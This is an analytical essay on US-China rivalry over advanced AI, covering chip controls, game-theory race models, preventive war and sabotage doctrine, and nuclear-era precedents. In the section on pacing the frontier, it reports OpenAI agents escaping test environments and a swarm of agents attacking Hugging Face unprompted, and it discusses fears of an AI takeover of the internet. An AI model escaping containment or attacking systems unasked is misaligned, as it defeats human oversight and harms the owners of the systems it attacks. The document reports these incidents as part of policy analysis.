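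This finding changes the usual worry about chip controls, because the state most likely to attack would be the United States after it had gained an AI monopoly. Its target would be Chinese laboratories that were about to catch up. The controls would make such an attack less necessary, because a long Chinese breakout time protects a monopoly without force, but they would also make the monopoly more likely.

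Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to act much more readily. They write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes this passage and likens MAIM to a hyperactive form of mutual assured destruction, in which pre-emptive action is a constant danger. But in an interview with Lawfare in early 2025, Hendrycks doubted that either the United States or China could count on a substantial lead. His argument for mutual deterrence therefore assumed the two were closer to parity than the chip figures now suggest.

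Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash give a low probability to war, while Hendrycks and his colleagues mainly expect sabotage, which costs less and can be denied. Both forecasts could be right. Their real disagreement is over how readily leaders would act on a danger that is still theoretical. Nuclear history gives some support to Burdette and Demelash. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it, although China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

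*Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war as one of several separate catastrophic risks of an AI race. It points out that making AI reliably do what its developers want would remove only one of those risks, that of an AI turning on its makers. An obedient American superintelligence might even frighten Beijing more than a disobedient one, since the American government could use it as it liked.

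### What the game models add

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model the race as a game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives the larger payoff, and a rushed AGI carries higher risks.

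Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the second gets 4. If both accelerate or both are careful, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, it has a 75% chance of being first. Both countries lose 1 if the first AGI was rushed. When its rival is careful, a country can expect 7.75 from accelerating and 7 from being careful. When its rival accelerates, it can expect 6 from accelerating and 4.75 from being careful. Both countries therefore accelerate and expect 6 each, although they could have expected 7 each if both had been careful.

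Now suppose a rushed AGI lowers each country's payoff by 4. A careful country facing a careful rival gets 7 and would get only 5.5 by accelerating, so an agreement to be careful can last. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. Similarly, Abraham and colleagues found that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

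The two countries in the RAND model are identical, so it cannot directly show the effect of a chip gap. In the example above, suppose the United States had a three-in-four chance of winning even when both countries accelerate. With the lower cost of 1, China would then get 4.5 from the race instead of 6. A country that expects less from racing has more reason to look for another option, but the model doesn't include one.

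*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but that the dominant outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, since repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. One possible reason is that a decisive breakthrough leaves no later round for punishment. Root also finds that if risks to both countries accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control, they could create conditions for cooperation on preventing the technology's spread.

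These models help show which beliefs matter, and in both, the outcome depends heavily on how much each government thinks it would gain by being first. They don't estimate how likely conflict is, because their results follow from payoffs the modellers choose.

### What Beijing believes

Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it really is. The little public evidence about what China's leaders believe suggests that they do not expect a decisive breakthrough soon.

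China's treatment of foreign chips is the best clue to whether it is racing to superintelligence. The roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s that Beijing left waiting in Hong Kong would have added perhaps 30 per cent to the AI computing power in China. A government that expected a contest for world domination in the next year or two would surely have let them in. Beijing may have had other motives, such as fear of hidden functions in American chips, but those would count for less in an emergency. Its plans also emphasise using AI throughout the economy, and the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 set targets for adoption by people and companies. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

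This makes an early Chinese attack unlikely, but beliefs can change quickly. Chinese leaders might decide that superintelligence was near if an American company announced, or Chinese spies discovered, that the company's systems were improving themselves without human help. They might also become alarmed without believing in superintelligence themselves, if they thought that Washington believed in it and would act on that belief. President Trump has given them some reason to think so, with statements such as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

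Import AI points out that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, as Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest, then explaining its importance to them could make the world more dangerous. Not telling them would be a poor solution, though. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war but also more likely to ignore the risk of losing control of AI. Leaders would also find out eventually, and those who learned of the danger suddenly would have little time to think.

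### Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power

Beijing's worst fear is that the United States could use superintelligence to impose its will on China. Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that it could. He argues that a country with superintelligence would need either to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

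A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even if an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. The defender could lower the odds further by using decoys or by moving its weapons at random, which no intelligence could predict. A cyberattack might disable the defender's command systems, but only for a while, and the defender could prepare by disconnecting them from outside networks.

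A near-perfect missile defence would be harder still. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Fearon notes that smugglers bring in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

Fearon thinks that even a huge economic lead would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the country that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Nikita Lalwani makes the same point about Russia. America's economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's, but its leverage is limited because Russia can always raise the risk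 of nuclear escalation over something it cares about enough.

Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas are at working out how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he cannot rule everything out, and that his argument would fail if, for instance, AI could control the minds of a country's generals. But he replies that if we assume superintelligence could have any power we can imagine, no policy could protect anyone from it, and racing would not make sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. His case is stronger for the systems likely to come first than for a mature superintelligence, about which nobody can say much with confidence. A country would also have to design new weapons, manufacture them and train soldiers to use them, which would give the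 other side some time to respond.

Fearon's argument affects both sides of the bargaining model. If China keeps its nuclear deterrent, it has less to lose from an American lead, so D is smaller. If China attacked early, America's nuclear weapons would still be intact and an open war would do China enormous damage, even if Fearon is wrong about the distant future. The country most tempted by a preventive war would again be the one that already had superintelligence and believed it no longer had to fear retaliation.

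Fearon does worry that AI might improve the chances of a first strike without making it reliable, and that in a severe crisis each side might then fear that the other was about to strike. He still thinks a deliberate attack out of the blue is unlikely, and that a threatened country would do better to make its weapons harder to destroy. China could build more mobile launchers and decoys or, as one of Fearon's colleagues has suggested, put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of foreign navies. These measures cost money and take years, but they are much safer than attacking the United States, and they would protect China whether or not the United States ever built a superintelligence.

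## The American temptation to dash for superintelligence

Chip controls favour the United States, so American leaders face temptations of their own. They could use their lead to reach superintelligence before China can respond, or use force to stop China from catching up. The first option requires no attack and already has advocates.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, and top priority for AI equipment in the Pentagon's system for allocating supplies. Rendall and colleagues cite the proposal as part of an American narrative that a race with China has already begun.

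### Why a gap could make hurrying attractive

If the two countries had equal computing power, an American dash for superintelligence would probably set off a Chinese one, and Washington would have accepted the dangers of haste for little gain. With today's gap in computing power, China could not keep up. ChinaTalk estimates that it would trail by 13 to 14 months without American work to follow. A dash therefore looks safe to anyone who ignores the possibility of sabotage.

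The gap may also shrink in the 2030s, as China's factories improve. An official who expects a large advantage in 2027 and a small one in 2033 has a reason to use the advantage early.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei was arguing for export controls, not a reckless sprint, but if a temporary lead can become permanent, a government has a strong incentive to sprint.

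### Why a gap could also make caution affordable

The same lead could give the Americans time to test their systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should compete fiercely partly for this reason. A healthy lead, he wrote, would give the country "room to maneuver", because it could use some of that time to make AI safe. He expected Washington to negotiate an international safety regime afterwards from a position of strength.

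Whether a lead encourages haste or caution depends on how long it will last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American superintelligence under control is worth 1 to Washington, a Chinese one is worth 0.3, and a disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that a rushed American system has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and a careful one 5 per cent.

| American position | Chance China is first if US rushes | Chance China is first if US is careful | Value of rushing | Value of care |
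|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead that lasts | 0% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Large lead that fades | 5% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| No lead | 40% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Washington does better by being careful if its lead will last. Otherwise it does better by rushing, and it gains most from rushing when its lead is large but will fade. So chip controls are more likely to encourage a dash if officials expect them to stop working than if officials expect them to last.

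The result also depends on how much Washington fears a Chinese superintelligence. If Washington valued one at 0.8 instead of 0.3, proceeding carefully would be the better choice in the middle row too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

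Others doubt that a dash would win anything permanent. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that disappears in months. Those percentages are a poor measure of how many months ahead the United States is, but the argument does not depend on them. Someone who believes in a decisive breakthrough can agree that leads fade quickly and conclude that the United States should hurry. Abiri disagrees because he doesn't expect the winner to be able to lock in its advantage.

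Rendall and colleagues find three further problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the Americans finished. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. And an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. They also cite Paul Triolo's simpler objection that nobody can guarantee an American victory. Triolo has written an essay on the race, *A Costly Illusion of Control: No Winners, Many Losers* (2025).

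### How much of the lead the United States could spend

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that delaying critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make models safer.

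But Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). To allow for a slowdown, he wanted that lead to be "as large as possible". He therefore asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported.

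If the lead is only seven months, it is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted. But each month of slowdown would shorten the lead by less than a month, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies hold each new model back for six extra months. Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would give companies more time to test a model before release, but would not slow the development of the next one.

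Limiting the companies' computing power would slow development, but a country's lag behind its rival grows only with the logarithm of the gap in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold gap produces a lag of 13 months. This implies that American laboratories would fall back a little over three months if they gave up half of their computing power, and six and a half months if they gave up three-quarters. This would be a one-time loss, and the gap would then hold steady as long as both countries' computing power grew at the same rate.

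In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, goes further and argues that the chip gap matters more than the few months between American and Chinese models. He puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. It could therefore match its rival's pace with about 29 per cent of its computing power. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 per cent of its own computing power left for safety and security.

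Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. By his figures, four Chinese laboratories working together would have more computing power than one leading American company. The American advantage would then depend on American companies pooling their chips too, which would be difficult because they compete with one another.

He also doubts that hurrying saves much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lead is worth little if spies can steal the model, so time spent on security protects it. These are good reasons to think that a moderate slowdown would sacrifice little, but they support a long one less well, because his argument depends on American laboratories still having models about as good as China's.

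Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view and sides with President Trump. Bauschard criticises Amodei from the other direction. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what leading would mean. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, schools and hospitals. If he is right, a lead measured in months between models is a poor guide to how dangerous a slowdown would be.

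### Who controls the programme

A national lead is useful for safety only if someone can decide to spend it. An American company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company. If it stops to test a model, the cost comes mainly from losing customers to that competitor, so the gap with China gives it little room. This is why Amodei's plan needs more than one careful company. It has three steps:

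- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. The second would need government support and is legally difficult, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

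In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. The leading company benefits from a rule that preserves the current ranking.

A government programme could end the race between American companies and use the country's entire lead for testing. But officials would also consider what the system could do to an enemy. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to take over the work by about 2027 or 2028, and the government has already become more involved. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company had also reportedly placed engineers with the National Security Agency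 to work on offensive cyber operations. Private companies still decide how fast to go, so an American dash now would be a commercial race that Washington encouraged. Government control would make it easier both to slow down and to dash.

### What American leaders did with the lead

The White House has described AI development as a race since Trump returned to office, and it called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban never became law. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

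American policy has been less consistent. No administration has set up the crash programme the commission wanted. The Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he ordered it in November 2025, applies AI to scientific research. Washington has also approved sales of the H200 to Chinese companies, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. According to NDTV, Trump had been reluctant to punish smuggling and copying because China could cut off rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones.

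The clearest cases of slowing down were OpenAI's responses to its own safety failures, and had nothing to do with China. The company paused some of its training after its agents escaped their test environments, and again after another escape in September. It also cancelled the planned release of a new model.

Amodei did refer to the lead when he called for a slower pace that month, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the country must not lose its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's commerce ministry also objected, because Amodei had called for tighter chip controls in his essay.

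On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures could make a dash for superintelligence more careful, but they don't limit its speed.

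In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. But he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wanted talks with China alongside firm export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) counts OpenAI among those who also want to pace AI development in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

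So both sides have used the lead to justify what they wanted. Those who want speed say it is small, and those who want caution say it is large enough to let America slow down. It is much harder to find anyone arguing in public that America should dash because China is too far behind to respond. Amodei's 2025 essay comes closest. Officials may say different things in private, but if the gap were driving American haste, supporters of haste would have more reason to advertise its size than to play it down.

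### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The other American option is to attack or sabotage Chinese AI to keep it from catching up. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one (see the previous section). The United States once held such a monopoly, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

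The United States first tried to slow the Soviet Union without force. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worked with Britain to buy up the uranium ore available outside the Soviet Union. This effort resembled today's chip controls, and it failed for reasons that are familiar today. The Soviets found ore in Central Asia and took more from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them details of the American design. Their first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

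In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would give up its own bombs only after inspections were in place. Moscow refused to accept inspections while the Americans kept their weapons. The plan's failure is discouraging for Aschenbrenner's idea of negotiating from strength, because it is the nearest precedent.

Several prominent people proposed using the monopoly more aggressively. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the ability of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, urged the West to press its demands while it alone had the bomb. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting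 Asset"* (1988) that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in American government and military circles up to 1954.

Washington never adopted the idea of preventive war, partly because it had few atomic bombs, only about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, estimated that a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make Moscow surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 review of American strategy, repeated the military objection and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address that September, calling it a weapon of dictators.

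The government had also misjudged how much time it had. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, so the test came about four years earlier than expected. Officials felt little urgency to use the monopoly while they believed it would last, and by the time they became alarmed it was gone. An estimate that China is more than a year behind could reassure officials in the same way, even if it is wrong.

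The military reasons for restraint are stronger today. The Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe with its army but could not then destroy American cities, whereas China has several hundred nuclear warheads. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they say a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

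The reasons for restraint apply less well to sabotage. Truman had to choose between leaving the Soviet programme alone and starting an enormous war. A president worried about Chinese AI could order a cyberattack that kills nobody and that the United States never admits. Few voters would find it repugnant because few would know about it, and it could succeed without defeating China, by delaying a laboratory for some months. A country with a shrinking lead might think that delay worthwhile, although China could respond with sabotage of its own.

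## The Chinese temptation to sabotage American AI

Chip controls slow Chinese AI development, but they don't limit China's ability to sabotage American laboratories. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about 13 months behind American ones if they had no American models to copy. To halve that lag without sabotage, China would have to quadruple its computing power relative to America's, and Huawei and SMIC can't make enough chips for that soon. Delaying American laboratories by six and a half months would also halve the lag, but China would have to delay all the leading ones.

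### From espionage to physical attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe sabotage under MAIM as ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage. Hendrycks and Khoja call for an escalation ladder, in which a state starts with mild measures, shows that it is willing to go further, and gives its rival time to stop.

Espionage doesn't delay anyone, but the chip gap makes it more attractive than any other step. China could steal a model that it lacks the computing power to train, and a spy in an American laboratory could tell Beijing whether a dash had begun. The penalties are light, usually an American indictment or sanctions, because governments expect one another to spy.

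Covert cyber operations could delay a laboratory by days or months. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so an interruption destroys only the work done since the last copy. A fault that nobody notices does more harm, because once it is found the developer has to work out which results it can still trust. According to Parrack, ordinary failures and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a few weeks of sabotage might look like bad luck. But if China delayed only the leading company, the American lead would shrink by at most that company's lead over its nearest American competitor. The victim could also rent computing power elsewhere, since cloud companies hold most of the chips that the leading laboratories don't use.

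China could also try to turn Americans against AI. In a scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential*, China exploits anger over lost jobs and unsafe AI, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Seven groups, which included former federal officials, played the American side between June 2025 and April 2026. They struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to decide who was responsible in time to respond. The scenario is fictional, but it shows how China might delay new data centres while Washington remained too unsure of China's role to retaliate.

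A physical attack could destroy a site that took a year or more to build, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the chip gap does not make that less dangerous. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, and the sites were within easy reach.

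China would probably also lose more than the United States in an exchange of sabotage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia sells enough computing power every 18 days to match Colossus 2, the largest American site. After an attack, the United States would wait longer for buildings and power equipment than for chips, as long as TSMC kept working. SMIC, by contrast, could not easily replace its Dutch lithography machines, and Washington could cut off Chinese companies' access to the chips they rent abroad.

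### When a year's delay would help China

Delaying the United States helps China only if China can use the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence takes 12 million chip-months of work. The United States starts with a million chips, and its stock quadruples every year. If nobody interferes, it finishes in 7.5 months. Now suppose that sabotage stops all American work for the first year while new chips keep arriving. Work then resumes with four million chips and finishes in month 14.6. The year-long stoppage delays the United States by only about seven months, because it does the work later with more chips.

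The table shows what this would mean for China, which starts its own project at the same time and suffers no retaliation.

| China's chips at the start | Growth of China's chips | China finishes | First, without sabotage | First, after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of America's | fourfold a year | month 11.5 | United States, by 4 months | China, by 3 months |
| A seventh of America's | fourfold a year | month 20.5 | United States, by 13 months | United States, by 6 months |
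| A seventh of America's | twofold a year | month 30.6 | United States, by 23 months | United States, by 16 months |

In the first row, sabotage wins China the race. The third row is closest to the present position, since China has about a seventh of America's computing power and Huawei's output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's. In that row, sabotage leaves the United States with a monopoly of well over a year. Chip controls therefore give Beijing a stronger motive for sabotage but make any delay less useful to it.

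A delay might still help China in ways that don't depend on chips. Beijing could use seven months to negotiate, though making its nuclear forces much harder to destroy would take years. A shorter American monopoly might also be worth something. But to hold the United States back until Chinese factories caught up, China would have to keep attacking an increasingly prepared country for years.

### Would the threat work?

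Beijing might get more from threatening sabotage than from carrying it out. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, describes how this could happen. China expects that American domination would harm the country, or at least the Communist Party, so it develops its own AI as fast as it can while threatening American data centres. Washington must then either keep racing and risk a Chinese attack or agree to slow down. If it would rather make concessions than fight a war, the two countries reach a settlement that limits both. China would gain a great deal from such a settlement if it expected to lose the race.

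Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI had begun to do all its own research could turn a small lead into a huge one. The chip gap supports their argument, since a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and treats the size of the capability gap as more important than who is ahead.

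Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects or prepare attacks on them, since that is their job. This is a good reason to expect preparations, but political leaders would decide whether to attack, and they have so far been much more cautious.

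Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question the threat itself. A country that gives up its programme because it fears sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage took place, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth V, the chance of successful sabotage is q, and an attack does extra damage k beyond the loss of the programme. A dash pays unless

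q × k > (1 − q) × V

If the chance of sabotage is 80 per cent, a country's loss from being sabotaged (k) must exceed a quarter of the value of a successful dash (V) to deter a dash. If k is zero, even near-certain sabotage is not a deterrent. A country that can rebuild quickly and still be ahead is harder to deter. The chip gap puts the United States in that position, so China's threat of sabotage is weaker than America's.

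Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every dash. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If China threatened sabotage only over the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, American companies might choose safer ones. If Washington ignored every warning, China would at least know what it was facing. These benefits are real, but much smaller than the benefit of preventing a dash.

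Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that inspections could let governments agree on an earlier warning line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares their proposal with the airstrikes that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended in 2023. Yudkowsky wanted an international ban first, with force used to enforce it against any country that stayed outside. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to come first and make agreements possible. Both plans assume that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of AI in time, and that an attack would prevent the next level.

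Mazarr and his colleagues think this assumption would make the world more dangerous. Because there is no obvious line between ordinary progress and a dash for superintelligence, each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A country that thought it could build superintelligence before being attacked would have a reason to hurry, since superintelligence might protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. That is partly right, but a public doctrine of sabotage would make officials more likely to treat uncertain intelligence as a reason to attack.

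They also disagree about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence depends on the projects staying vulnerable. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace depended instead on each side being able to survive a first strike and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the same history and recommend making American AI resilient enough to withstand an attack. Given the chip gap, they have the better case for the United States, which can already recover faster than China. Better protection would further reduce what Beijing could hope to gain from an attack.

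### What players do in war games

No government has faced this choice, so RAND has simulated it. In six sessions in 2025, participants played the president's senior security advisers. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, they learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair flaws in software, and that American spies were losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks on American banks, factories and telephone networks followed. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or use the remaining access before it disappeared, although they didn't know how good the system was or whether Beijing was behind the attacks.

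The players were American, but Chinese officials could reason the same way. If American AI learned to secure American networks first, China would lose the access it needs for espionage and covert sabotage. Faced with that prospect, Chinese leaders might feel that they had to act soon or not at all, whatever the state of the chip race. Players risk nothing by escalating, though, so the sessions probably overstate how readily real officials would do it.

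RAND has since designed a game about preventive action, called Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, April 2026) describes the design and offers first observations and hypotheses from early plays. The game is meant to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It covers both the American and the Chinese temptation, because it includes attacks meant to secure a lead and attacks meant to keep the other side from reaching AGI first. A few early plays can suggest what to look for, but they can't show how likely an attack is.

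### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, if they had fought that country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The first and third conditions fit a Chinese attack on American AI, since China and the United States fought in Korea and have very different foreign policies.

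Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes much more often than they have done it. Allied forces attacked Germany's programme in the Second World War. Iran, Israel and the United States all bombed Iraqi facilities between 1980 and 1991, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor in the 1980s, and Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. The United States considered attacking the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean programmes but held back each time. Israel was the only country attacked that had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991, during a war, but did not hit the Dimona reactor. So there is little precedent for China bombing data centres in the United States, which has nuclear weapons.

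How much time the attacks gained is often disputed. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq never built a bomb. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much larger weapons programme. Its staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand. The programme was making progress when the 1991 war stopped it.

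Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of covert sabotage. It appears to have destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. American officials claimed the wider operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the sabotage achieved little, because Iran went on installing centrifuges and producing more enriched uranium. Iran also learned to protect its equipment better.

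After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later claimed one to two years. Whichever is right, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later.

A year's delay might matter more in AI, where a year can separate one generation of models from the next. But a model and its code, unlike a centrifuge hall, can be copied to another site in hours. The Iraqi case is also a warning for Beijing. Competing companies develop American AI, and they publish and sell much of what they make. A Chinese attack might persuade Washington to take over their work and finish it in secret as fast as possible.

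### Cheaper answers to the controls

China has less dangerous ways to respond to the controls. It can steal technology, which saves research and gives it designs it could not easily develop, although it still has to make the chips. It can also subsidise its own industry. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Subsidies can't quickly produce EUV machines or enough high-bandwidth memory, so they will probably help China more in the 2030s than in the next two years.

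Restricting rare earth exports has brought China faster results. These metals go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles, drones and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. In July the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over magnets.

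Beijing extended its controls in October 2025 to more metals, to some goods made abroad with Chinese material, and to supplies for advanced chip factories. Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100 per cent. After he met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the new measures for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

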